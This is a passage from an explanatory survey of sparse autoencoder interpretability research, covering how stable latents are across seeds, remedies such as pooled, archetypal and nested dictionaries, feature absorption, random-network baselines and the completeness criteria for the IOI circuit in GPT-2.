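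Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much each group of latents matters by masking latents, which means removing their contributions from the SAE's output. They measured how much of the variance in the activations the SAE still explained, and how much worse GPT-2 predicted the next token when the reduced output was put back into it. An unstable latent was active on 0.18% of tokens on average and a stable one on 0.44%, so the researchers masked four unstable latents for every stable one. At those averages, the unstable group was active more often in total. Masking it still had little effect on either measure, while masking the stable group worsened both much more.

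This is good evidence that a dictionary's unstable latents contribute little to its overall performance, but weaker evidence about what each one does when active. A latent that is active on one token in ten thousand can hardly change an average over ordinary text, even if it is decisive for that token.

Although the unstable latents differed from run to run, their decoder vectors lay in a similar region of the activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues measured the *effective rank* of each group, roughly the number of dimensions its decoder vectors spread over. For groups of equal size, the effective rank was 59–65% of the available 768 dimensions for unstable latents and 80–81% for stable ones. The main directions of the unstable group in one run also captured most of the variation among the unstable vectors in other runs.

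This fits the theoretical explanation that a set of activations can determine a subspace without determining the axes within it. However, 59–65% of 768 dimensions is 450 to 500 dimensions. Agreement on such a large subspace is much weaker than agreement on a particular plane, such as one that might contain the days of the week.

A synthetic experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues shows the mechanism on a smaller scale. Each data point was the sum of eight features drawn from a set of 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the features pointed in general directions, and SAEs trained with different seeds recovered them almost perfectly. The other twenty all lay in one plane, and the corresponding latents reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25.

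The twenty features did exist in this experiment, so the SAEs had missed the right answer rather than chosen between equally correct ones. Gerasimov and colleagues took the data points on which exactly one unstable latent was active, subtracted the contributions of all the other latents, and grouped what was left into clusters. The centres of the clusters matched the true features much better than the original latents had, so the data contained some of the information the SAEs had missed. This procedure requires knowing how many features to look for, which nobody knows for GPT-2. Gerasimov and colleagues also accept that the experiment shows only that this mechanism can produce unstable latents, not that it produces all the unstable latents in real models.

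### Why the estimates differ

The average reappearance of 75% is higher than the 42% and 30% that Paulo and Belrose found, partly because their matching rule is stricter. Two SAEs may add nearly the same direction to the reconstruction but use different encoder vectors to detect when to add it. Gerasimov and colleagues count this as a match, but Paulo and Belrose may not. Paulo and Belrose's dictionaries were also two and eight times as large, and in their experiments larger dictionaries overlapped less. The two studies also used different models and attached the SAEs at different places.

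One-to-one matching, however, explains very little of the difference. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their analysis with the Hungarian algorithm, the set of matched latents had a Jaccard overlap of 0.98 with the original set. Paulo and Belrose also found almost no difference between the two methods. Neither paper measured how much each of the remaining differences contributes, so the percentages apply only to the particular SAEs and rules used.

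Both papers do find that TopK SAEs are less stable than ReLU SAEs trained with a penalty. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types of SAE, each with 16,384 latents, on the same layer of GPT-2. JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate activation threshold for each latent, and HierarchicalTopK trains a single dictionary to work at several values of $k$.

| SAE type | Active latents | Variance explained | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
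|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK, $k = 32$ | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK, $k = 64$ | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |

The ReLU SAE had almost no unstable latents but the worst reconstruction. JumpReLU had about a third as many unstable latents as TopK and reconstructed nearly as well at a similar sparsity, so the trade-off between stability and reconstruction isn't strict.

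Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found the opposite order on Pythia-160M, where TopK SAEs were the most consistent and ReLU SAEs were less so. They averaged the cosine similarities of matched pairs instead of counting latents above a threshold, and they chose the settings that gave the most consistent results for each type of SAE. Their ReLU SAEs had many latents that were rarely active, and these matched poorly, which lowered the average. Which type is more stable therefore seems to depend on the model, the settings and the measure.

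### Whether more training data helps

To study how the amount of training data affects the latents, Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference SAE of the same design trained on 500 million. With 5 million tokens, the SAEs already reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference, but most of their latents were different. On Gemma 2 2B, the researchers used BatchTopK SAEs, which fix the average number of active latents per token across a batch instead of the number for each token. By Paulo and Belrose's rule, these SAEs shared 2% of their latents with the reference at 5 million tokens, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. For ReLU SAEs, the share rose from 28% to 47%.

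Agreement between the encoder and decoder matchings is poor evidence that two latents mean the same thing. At 5 million tokens, both matchings already gave the same partner for 67% of the BatchTopK latents, but few of these pairs had cosines above 0.7 yet. In one pair from a ReLU SAE on which the matchings agreed, with middling similarity, the latent from the small run was active on medical words and its partner on mathematical expressions and code.

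This was not a test of random seeds. Ghosh and colleagues did not compare two SAEs both trained on 500 million tokens, so it is unclear how close 29% is to the maximum. The runs may also have shared their starting weights. In two of the paper's three examples of matched pairs, the latent has the same index in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely if the starting weights had differed. If the runs did share starting weights, independent runs would probably agree less than these figures suggest.

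Paulo and Belrose describe a similar problem with Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2. DeepMind's interpretability team told them that all the SAEs in the collection were trained with the same seed. Another group had matched latents between neighbouring layers in that collection, and Paulo and Belrose think this success probably depended on the shared seed.

Gerasimov and colleagues varied the seed while increasing the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. On GPT-2, the share of unstable latents fell, then levelled off at about 8%. The share of stable latents was still growing at 10 billion tokens, but more and more slowly. More data therefore makes runs more similar, but in this setting it would not make them agree completely.

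Ghosh and colleagues proved that, as the total amount of data grows, an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of it converges to the same features as one trained on all of it. They assumed, among other things, that every best solution contains the same features, which is disputed for language models. Their result therefore gives no reason to expect that more data would make SAEs trained with different seeds learn the same features.

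### Pooling several runs

Other remedies change how researchers build the dictionary. The most direct keeps only latents that many runs find. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the decoder vectors from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and selected the 16,384 vectors with the highest reappearance probability. They initialized a new SAE with these vectors and trained it briefly, on about 2 million tokens.

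The new SAE contained far fewer unstable latents and explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. On SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs, its average score for automatic descriptions rose from 0.818 to 0.850. It did slightly worse on two tests that remove latents to change what a classifier detects, where scores fell from 0.269 to 0.258 and from 0.107 to 0.090.

The main drawback is that researchers have to train several SAEs to get one, though a modest number was enough. The brief training also moved some latents towards directions that fewer runs find. This suggests that removing all the less reproducible directions would make reconstruction worse.

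### Tying the dictionary to the data

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, restrict where the decoder vectors can point. In an ordinary SAE they can take any direction, including directions that no real activation resembles. In an archetypal SAE, every decoder vector is a weighted average of real activations, with weights that are not negative and add up to 1. Learning a weight for each of several hundred million activations would be impractical, so Fel and colleagues first group the activations into 32,000 clusters and use the cluster centres. The relaxed version also allows a small correction:

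$$D = WC + \Lambda,$$

where the rows of $C$ are the cluster centres, $W$ contains the weights, $\Lambda$ is the correction, whose size has a fixed limit, and each row of $D$ is a decoder vector.

On DINOv2, a vision model from Meta, the average cosine similarity between matched decoder vectors from different runs rose from 0.54 for a TopK SAE to 0.93. The variance explained hardly changed, at 89.3% against 89.5%. Older dictionary learning methods were about as consistent but explained only 55–67% of the variance.

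Fel and colleagues also tested whether the latents correspond to real objects. They made collages from a known set of objects, ran vision models on them, and measured how accurately the best single latent for each object detected it. On DINOv2, the relaxed archetypal SAE reached 94% accuracy and a TopK SAE reached 81%.

In the paper's pseudocode, $W$ starts as an identity matrix and $\Lambda$ as zero, so each decoder vector starts at a particular cluster centre. Runs that use the same centres therefore begin with the same dictionary, whatever the seed. Some of the improvement may come from removing random initialisation rather than from a training objective that determines the features better.

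The dictionary also contained nearly parallel vectors. Its coherence was 0.97, compared with 0.73 for the TopK SAE, so it was further from meeting the classical conditions for unique codes. Fel and colleagues tested only vision models. When Gerasimov and colleagues tried the method on activations from text, they could not get competitive reconstruction.

### Ordering the latents

Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, give the latents a fixed order. They change the loss so that the first latent must reconstruct the activation as well as it can alone, then the first two together, and so on:

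$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell} p(\ell)\, \lVert h - \hat h_{1:\ell} \rVert^2,$$

where $\hat h_{1:\ell}$ is the reconstruction from the first $\ell$ latents only and $p(\ell)$ sets how much each length counts. The most useful features should then come first in every run. Matryoshka SAEs, an earlier design, do the same with only a handful of lengths, and within each of the resulting groups the order remains free.

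Differences in the order of latents between dictionaries are harmless, so fixing the order would achieve little by itself. The hope is that the extra requirements also exclude dictionaries that perform equally well only when all their latents are used together. In a synthetic test with 100 known features in 80 dimensions, the ordered SAEs matched the true features with an average cosine of 0.81, compared with 0.48 for ordinary TopK SAEs. In a second synthetic test with different data, they were about as consistent as the other designs.

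Wang and colleagues trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on Gemma 2 2B from nine seeds. The ordered SAEs agreed better across seeds than Matryoshka SAEs did among the first thousand or so latents, but worse over the whole dictionary. They also took more compute to train and reconstructed the model's activations slightly less accurately.

A shared seed can inflate agreement between SAEs. In another experiment on Pythia-70M, two ordered SAEs that started from the same weights but were trained on different text had an average cosine similarity of about 0.8. Wang and colleagues suspect that the later latents had barely moved from their starting positions, in which case much of this agreement existed before training.

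### Controlling how often latents are active

The method in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* adjusts the encoder's biases during training to control how often each latent is active. A latent with a lower bias needs a stronger signal to become active. The basic algorithm keeps activations sparse without letting any latent become permanently inactive. The paper proves that this recovers all the true features if the data follow the paper's statistical model. The version for language models, Group Bias Adaptation, assigns latents to groups with different target frequencies and adjusts the biases to meet those targets.

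This addresses the difficulty of representing both very common and very rare features in one SAE. On models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, the paper reports better reconstruction, sparsity and consistency than other methods. The method also requires someone to set the target frequencies, and the right ones for a language model's features are unknown.

### Training on the model's own text

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, investigate whether the SAE's training text causes features to change with the seed. If the text is unlike anything the model learned from, an SAE may pick up peculiarities of the text instead of features of the model. To avoid this, they generated the text with the model itself, giving it only the beginning-of-document marker as a prompt. They trained two SAEs from different seeds on each dataset and counted the matched decoder vectors with a cosine similarity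 of at least 0.7.

On Pythia-2.8B, the two SAEs shared 29% of their latents when trained on the model's own text. They shared between 13% and 22% when trained on any of three datasets of instructions and answers, a kind of text the model had not been trained to handle. On Pythia-1.4B, the shared percentage was only about 0.1 points higher with the model's own text than with two of the three datasets.

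Ordinary web text did at least as well as the model's own text in nearly every comparison. The only exception across five models was on GPT-2, where the model's own text gave a share half a percentage point higher than one of two web datasets. On Llama 3.1 8B, the share was about 10% with all three datasets. Researchers who already use varied web text would gain little stability from generating some 100 million tokens for each model. Unsuitable data can make instability worse, but it does not appear to be the main cause.

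### Consistency as a standard score

Most papers on SAEs report reconstruction and sparsity, and neither shows whether a second run would find the same latents. Song and colleagues argue that papers should routinely report consistency as well. Their proposed score matches two dictionaries of $m$ vectors one to one and averages the absolute cosines:

$$\text{PW-MCC}(A, A') = \frac{1}{m} \max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \left|\cos\left(a_i, a'_{\pi(i)}\right)\right|,$$

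where $\pi$ runs over all possible pairings. The score needs no threshold. It does treat two opposite vectors as a perfect match, although in an SAE without negative coefficients they would represent different features.

TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents, trained on the residual stream of Pythia-160M, scored 0.80. To check that the score reflects meaning, Song and colleagues had a language model describe both latents in each pair and rate the similarity of the two descriptions from 1 to 10. The ratings averaged 8.3 for pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58 and 1.7 for pairs with a cosine similarity of about 0.1.

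Latents can vary widely around an average of 0.80. Those active fewer than 2.4 times per million tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.51 with their partners, while the most active ones averaged 0.96. Song and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the score by activation frequency. Computing the score requires at least one more training run for every SAE evaluated.

### A useful decomposition or a defect

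Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAE features are a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, not a complete list of what the model uses. On this view, it is not a problem if a second run finds different features, just as two maps can divide the same country into different regions. Song and colleagues treat the disagreement between runs as a defect that better training can largely remove. They reply that even a useful decomposition is more useful if it is stable, because researchers can then reuse each other's labels and replicate each other's findings. They accept that a single run is enough for exploration, but think that claims about causes or safety need a measurement of stability. Any circuit built from latents also inherits their instability.

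Their synthetic experiments complicate both positions, because runs can disagree even when each has found all the true features. With 80 true features and an SAE of 160 latents, every true feature had a close match in the dictionary, with an average cosine of 0.95. Dictionaries from different runs matched each other at only 0.77, because each run used the spare latents differently. With 800 true features and only 80 latents, the dictionaries were incomplete and the runs agreed even less, at 0.60. Nobody knows how many features a language model has, so a low score on a real model could come from spare latents or from missing features.

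High agreement between seeds can also be misleading. A method that ignored the activations and always returned the same dictionary would score a perfect 1. A remedy is convincing only if it also improves results on a test with known answers, as archetypal SAEs did with the collages, or at least still reconstructs the activations well, as pooling did.

The right reading may differ from concept to concept. If a concept fills a plane with no preferred axes, making every run return the same axes only establishes a convention. But when the model does use particular directions, as in Gerasimov and colleagues' synthetic data, a method that makes runs consistently return those directions reveals something about the model.

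This disagreement matters little for the half of the GPT-2 latents that return in nearly every run. It matters most for rare features, which match worst between runs and may be the ones a safety researcher cares about most. If a single SAE has no latent for a rare, dangerous behaviour, that is poor evidence that the model does not represent the behaviour, since training with another seed might have produced one.

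## How features change with dictionary size, and what random networks show

Anyone who trains an SAE has to choose how many latents it has, and nobody knows the right number. SAEs of different sizes divide the same activations into different features, even when each feature looks sensible.

### Feature splitting

One latent in a small SAE often corresponds to several narrower latents in a larger one, which researchers call *feature splitting*. For example, a latent for punctuation marks may be replaced by separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks. The larger SAE may then have no latent for punctuation in general, although the narrower latents' decoder vectors still share the punctuation direction as a component.

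Splitting does little harm if a researcher can find all the pieces. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) describe an SAE for Gemma 2 2B with one latent for tokens that begin with lowercase "l" and another for those that begin with capital "L". To detect such splits, they trained a classifier on the best one, two, three or more latents for a letter and scored it by F1, which is high only if the classifier catches most of the right tokens and few others. If an extra latent raised F1 by more than 0.03, they counted it as another piece of the same feature.

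A larger SAE might also have latents for things the smaller one misses altogether. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) developed a way to tell the two cases apart in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They wanted to know whether SAEs find *canonical* units, meaning a set of features that is unique, complete and atomic (impossible to break down further).

### Moving latents between dictionaries

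*SAE stitching* inserts latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measures the change in reconstruction error. The error falls if a latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked, and rises if the smaller SAE already represented the latent's information, which is then added twice.

Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so Leask and colleagues sorted latents by cosine similarity instead. On GPT-2, a latent usually lowered the error if its cosine similarity to every decoder vector in the smaller SAE was below 0.7, and usually raised it otherwise. They called latents below this threshold "novel" and the rest "reconstruction latents". On Gemma 2 2B, the threshold was 0.4.

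Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents. Of the 1,536 latents, 657 were novel, and adding them all to the smaller SAE cut its squared error by almost 10%. The full difference in error between the two SAEs was about 18%, so the novel latents account for roughly half of it. One novel latent was active on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts in the smaller SAE had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. Different seeds cannot explain most of this, because when Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of equal size, 94% of latents had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.7.

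They could not simply add the reconstruction latents to the smaller SAE, so they replaced its similar latents with them. This almost always reduced the number of active latents per token. Some of the new latents resembled several old ones, which suggests that the larger SAE had merged features as well as split them.

The sparsity penalty encourages such mergers. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes independently. Six latents can describe every coloured shape, but two must be active at a time. With nine latents, one for each combination, only one needs to be active. A larger SAE has room for all nine, and using them lowers its penalty, even if the model never represents "blue square" as a unit.

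To look for merged features, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a *meta-SAE*, on the 49,152 decoder vectors of a GPT-2 SAE instead of on activations. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four to describe each decoder vector. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked out that latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The parts also resembled the latents of a small SAE trained directly on activations.

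However, the decomposition is rough, because the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors. The parts therefore leave out much of the "Einstein" direction. Writing a vector as a sum also doesn't show that the model builds it from those parts. The stitching result is firmer, and it shows that the small SAEs lacked information that larger ones had. Leask and colleagues leave open whether canonical units exist and advise researchers to try several SAE sizes and choose the one that suits the task.

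### The latent that misses "short"

Absorption, the distortion that can merge "weekday" into "Tuesday", would explain why "starts with a capital E" appears among the parts of the Einstein latent. In absorption, a general latent stops responding to certain cases, and more specific latents take over its direction there. Chanin and colleagues studied this using first letters, because the correct first letter of every token is known.

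They prompted Gemma 2 2B to name the first letter of a word and trained a linear classifier, or *probe*, for each letter on the model's activations. The probe for S provides a direction for "starts with S". They then examined a layer-3 SAE with about 16,000 latents:

1. One latent looked like a "starts with S" detector, with an F1 of 0.81.
2. On the token "short" it was silent, although the probe detected the S and the model could name the letter.
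3. A latent for the word "short" was active instead. Its decoder vector had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it was about five times as active, so it added a similar amount of the S direction.
4. When the researchers set this latent to zero, the model's preference for the letter S fell sharply. No other latent had a comparable effect.
5. When they removed the S direction from the latent's decoder vector and repeated the ablation, the large effect disappeared.

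The last step matters most. Without it, one could object that the "short" latent affects the answer through some other property of the word.

Chanin and colleagues also proved that the sparsity penalty rewards this arrangement. Take two perpendicular feature directions of length 1, a parent $f_1$ ("starts with S") and a child $f_2$ ("short"), where the child never occurs without the parent. Let $\delta$ be the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. The parent latent has decoder vector $f_1$ and the child latent has $f_2 + \delta f_1$. When both features are present, the latents take the values $1-\delta$ and $1$, and the reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$:

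$$(1-\delta) f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2.$$

The average penalty from the two latents is proportional to

$$p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10},$$

where $p_{11}$ is the probability that both features are present and $p_{10}$ the probability that the parent occurs alone. More absorption always means a lower penalty. In their synthetic example, the parent was present in 25% of cases and the child in 5%, so full absorption lowers this sum from 0.30 to 0.25. The proof lets the child's decoder vector grow longer. If its length has to stay at 1, the sum falls only to about 0.27, but absorption still wins.

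An SAE trained on this synthetic data absorbed the parent feature, but when all the features occurred independently, it recovered every one. Training also favors absorption in SAEs without an explicit sparsity penalty, since a TopK SAE that represents "short" with one active latent instead of two can use the freed slot for something else. Absorption doesn't require a strict hierarchy either. When 5% of the child feature's occurrences came without the parent, the parent latent was still noticeably weaker whenever the child was present.

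Chanin and colleagues calculated the absorption rate by dividing the number of absorbed tokens by the number of tokens the probe classified correctly. They counted a token as absorbed only if every main latent for the letter was inactive and a single other latent, aligned with the probe, had by far the largest effect on the answer. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of DeepMind's SAEs for Gemma 2 and Chanin and colleagues' own SAEs for Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. The rate was higher in wider SAEs and in those with fewer active latents. It varied widely between letters and showed no obvious pattern across layers.

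These rates are probably underestimates. The count leaves out cases where the main latent is only weakened or where several latents share the absorbed direction. It also stops at layer 17 of Gemma, because by then attention has moved the information about the letter to the position of the answer, so ablating the original token has little effect.

Tuning the sparsity does not solve the problem. First-letter latents were usually right when active but missed many words in SAEs with few active latents, and they missed fewer words but were wrong more often in SAEs with many. No SAE matched the probe. If a latent is used to detect deceptive behaviour, the missed cases are the main concern, and the examples where it is most active will not reveal them.

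### Nested dictionaries

In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the incentive with Matryoshka SAEs. The latents in these SAEs form nested groups, and each group has to reconstruct the activation without using later latents.

A small model trained on children's stories illustrates the problem. A 300-latent SAE had a latent for female words that was active on "she", "girl" and the name "Lily". In a 1,000-latent SAE, the corresponding latent was not active on "Lily", which had its own latent. Nested training penalizes this gap. If the female latent is in the first group and is not active on "Lily", the first group reconstructs that activation badly, and a "Lily" latent in a later group cannot reduce the first group's error.

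In a synthetic test with a known hierarchy, an ordinary SAE absorbed parent features, while a Matryoshka SAE recovered them almost exactly. On Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 40 active latents per token, Bussmann and colleagues report that Matryoshka SAEs had a much lower absorption rate but slightly worse reconstruction. The decoder vectors were also less similar to one another, which Bussmann and colleagues take as a sign of fewer merged features. *Tree SAE* (2026), which proposes another hierarchical design, interprets lower similarity the same way. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) instead uses matching pursuit to select the SAE's latents.

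Reducing absorption does not make a dictionary unique. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nested training does not guarantee the same useful features in every run or at every sparsity level.

Nested training may also discard detail. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) analyses when an SAE should represent a family of concepts, such as apple, banana and pear, by the shared direction "fruit" alone. The paper calls this absorption too, but here the parent replaces the children, the reverse of what happened in the "short" example.

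In their model, each child is the parent direction plus a perpendicular part of length $\alpha$, and the SAE pays a penalty $\lambda$ for every active latent. With $k$ children present, separate latents cost $\lambda k$ and leave no error. A single parent latent costs $\lambda$ and leaves a squared error of $\alpha^2 k$. The parent alone is therefore cheaper when

$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

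For $\alpha = 0.5$ and three children, the threshold is 0.375. If the first group of a Matryoshka SAE already contains the parent, the only remaining choice is whether to add each child's own part, which adds $\lambda$ to the loss and subtracts $\alpha^2$, so the threshold falls to $\alpha^2 = 0.25$. At a penalty of 0.3, an ordinary SAE would therefore keep apple and banana separate, but a Matryoshka SAE would not. Zhang and colleagues confirmed the shift on synthetic data, but their argument for it is heuristic and assumes that the parent is in the first group.

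Nesting also didn't help in a harder synthetic test without any hierarchy. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated data from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at once. They gave each SAE the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. When some features were much more frequent than others, as in language, the SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. But Matryoshka (nested), BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them frequent ones, and TopK recovered 43%. The features occurred independently, so there was no absorption for nesting to prevent, but the test shows that SAEs can miss most of the true features even without that distortion.

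### Labels for latents of untrained models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) asked whether a language model must have learned something for automatic labels to be good.

They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of the same models. In one version, they replaced every weight with random noise that had the same mean and variance as the original weights. In another, they kept the trained token vectors and randomised the rest. A third was the model before training. Llama 3.1 70B then wrote a label for each of 100 latents per SAE and used the label to judge whether a highlighted token activated the latent.

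For the largest model, the scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped. Heap and colleagues also ran a noise control, in which they used the trained model but gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, so the activations no longer contained consistent information about the text. The control's scores were close to chance.

The noise control shows that the labelling procedure does not give good scores indiscriminately. The random networks' latents follow a real property of the text, not something the network learned. A random transformer still turns each token into a distinctive vector, so an SAE can find a latent for that token. At every depth, the randomised models' latents tended to activate on only one or a few different tokens. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features.

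The experiment therefore shows that a high average label score is not enough to conclude that an SAE has found learned computation. Heap and colleagues say explicitly that the experiment does not show that SAEs trained on real models find nothing more than SAEs trained on random networks.

Defenders of SAEs can cite two earlier studies in which training made a difference. Bricken and colleagues (2023) found that automatic scores clearly separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. Heap and colleagues reply that in their own experiments the gap appeared in small models and narrowed in larger ones. They also argue that chess differs from language because useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, need not be rare in the data, while many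 language concepts are. Defenders could also say that an SAE trained on a random network correctly describes what little the network does, but this would mean that a good label is not evidence of learning.

Korznikov and colleagues randomized parts of the SAE rather than the language model. They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B with some parts fixed at random values. In the version that did best, each decoder vector could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. For BatchTopK SAEs, this version scored 0.88 for automatic labels, compared with 0.90 for ordinary training.

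This version is only partly random. A cosine of 0.8 allows a vector to turn by 37 degrees from its starting direction, which leaves up to 36% of its squared length free to learn. SAEs with completely fixed parts did clearly worse on some measures. With JumpReLU, they explained 58–60% of the variance, compared with 85% for ordinary training. With a fixed encoder, only about 30% of BatchTopK latents had a label score above 0.7. These results show that the usual scores are too easy to achieve, but they are much weaker evidence that training achieves nothing. Korznikov and colleagues call their findings "not a verdict against SAEs".

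### What a label establishes, and which tests go further

A label that scores well shows that a latent's activity follows a recognisable pattern in the tested text, but not that the latent activates on every case of the pattern. Korznikov and colleagues scored each label on 50 passages that activated the latent and 50 random passages that did not. If a "starts with S" latent missed "short", its label could still score almost perfectly, because few of the random passages would contain that word. A high score also does not show whether the feature is atomic, whether it would appear with another seed or whether the model uses it.

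The last of these questions requires interventions, and three tests separate the possible answers.

*Necessity* means that the behaviour weakens when a researcher removes the latent's contribution. The "short" latent passed this test for naming the letter S. Absorption can make the test misleading, because removing the main S latent has no effect on "short", where it is already at zero. A researcher might wrongly conclude that the model does not use the S direction there.

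*Sufficiency* means that adding the latent's direction produces the behaviour where it was absent. Chanin and colleagues combined the two tests by setting the latent for a word's true first letter to zero and raising the latent for another letter to its usual strength. With the best SAEs, in layers 7 to 9, this shifted the model's answers substantially towards the new letter on average, but the effect ranged from a complete change for some words to none for others.

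*Specificity* means that the intervention changes the intended behaviour and little else, and that other directions do not have the same effect. Leask and colleagues ablated the latents most relevant to one category of text, then checked whether a classifier for that category lost accuracy while classifiers for other categories kept theirs. On GPT-2, scores on this test tended to fall as the dictionary grew, though not steadily.

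Adding a direction to a model's activations can produce the expected effect even when the direction isn't specific to one concept. Zhang and colleagues added the direction for a parent category, such as "fruit", to the activations of Pythia-160M, and the model's preference for that category rose. Reversing the direction reversed the effect, and random directions had smaller effects. But the direction for one of the category's members had the same typical effect as the direction for the category itself. The result supports a claim about the subspace that the category and its members share, not about a particular "fruit" latent.

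A test that combines sufficiency and specificity still needs a baseline. In the RAVEL test, researchers transfer latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and check whether the model now gives Japan as Paris's country but still gives French as its language. Korznikov and colleagues' partly random SAEs scored 0.73 and ordinary ones 0.72. SAEs with completely fixed decoder vectors scored 0.57–0.62, so learned directions helped, but less than the score of an ordinary SAE alone would suggest. RAVEL also trains a mask to choose which latents to transfer from a dictionary of tens of thousands. A high score therefore shows that some combination of latents can make the edit, which is weak evidence about any one of them.

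## What makes a circuit complete, and why redundancy hides parts of it

Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name mover heads in GPT-2 small to check whether their indirect object identification (IOI) circuit was missing anything. To their surprise, the logit difference between the right and wrong names fell by only 5%. They proposed three criteria for judging a circuit, and most later work on completeness starts from these.

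### Three criteria

Let $M$ be the full model and $C$ a circuit within it. $F(C)$ is the average logit difference when everything outside $C$ is ablated, and $C \setminus K$ is the circuit without the components in $K$.

- *Faithfulness* requires $|F(M) - F(C)|$ to be small.
- *Completeness* requires the incompleteness score $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ to be small for every subset $K$ of the circuit. The circuit and the model should respond alike to the same damage.
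- *Minimality* requires that for every component $v$ in the circuit there is some $K$ for which $|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$ is large. In other words, $v$ must matter at least once, possibly only after other parts have gone.

A model with two parallel paths shows how the incompleteness score works. Let the input $X$ be 0 or 1, let components A and B each copy it, and let the output be $Y = A \text{ or } B$. The circuit that contains only A is perfectly faithful, because the output still equals $X$ when B is ablated to 0. But if $X = 1$ and we remove $K = \{A\}$ from both the circuit and the model, the circuit outputs 0 while the model outputs 1, because B still copies $X$. The incompleteness score is therefore 1, the largest possible.

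The example also shows why minimality needs the set $K$. The circuit {A, B} is complete, but removing A alone changes nothing, which would suggest that A is unnecessary. If B has already been removed, removing A takes the output from 1 to 0.

### How the IOI circuit scored

The IOI circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. The "S" in one class's name stands for the subject, the repeated name in the prompt.

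| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about a name to the token after it |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Signal that a name has occurred before, and where |
| Induction | 4 | Produce the same signal with help from the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from the repeated name |
| Name mover | 3 | Copy the remaining name to the output |
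| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over the copying when the name movers are missing |

The circuit's logit difference was 3.10, compared with 3.56 for the full model, so the circuit kept 87% of the performance. Every head passed the minimality test, some only narrowly. Two of the backup heads each added 0.04, about 1% of the model's logit difference, and only after Wang and colleagues had removed other heads that write names to the output.

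Completeness was harder to test because a set of 26 heads has $2^{26}$ subsets, or about 67 million. Testing them all at one per second would take more than two years. For a circuit of 1,000 edges, the number of subsets has 302 digits.

Wang and colleagues therefore tested a small sample. Ten random subsets all gave low scores, and so did removing each class of heads in turn. They then used a greedy search, adding heads to $K$ one at a time to raise the score. This found subsets with scores as high as 3.09, or 87% of the model's full logit difference, so the best-known circuit in the field is incomplete by their own criterion. One set consisted of two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head. Most of the sets mixed several classes in this way, so it was hard to tell from them what the circuit was missing.

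The less complete of two circuits can even score higher on faithfulness. Wang and colleagues also built a simpler circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative heads, and its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's. When they knocked out random subsets or whole classes of heads from both, the model did much better than the circuit, so they didn't need a greedy search to show that the circuit was incomplete.

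### The removal test

Because a sample of subsets can easily miss the worst ones, many later papers use the removal test instead, which deletes the whole circuit and so tests only the subset $K = C$. Removing all of $C$ from the circuit leaves nothing, which gives a logit difference near zero, so if the circuit is complete, the model without $C$ should also have a logit difference near zero. Faithfulness tests the opposite extreme, where $K$ is empty.

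If the behaviour survives the removal of a circuit, the circuit is incomplete. In the two-path example, removing A leaves $Y = 1$, so the circuit {A} is incomplete. But a circuit can also be incomplete even if removing it eliminates the behaviour. For instance, it might contain a component that feeds both paths but include only one of the paths.

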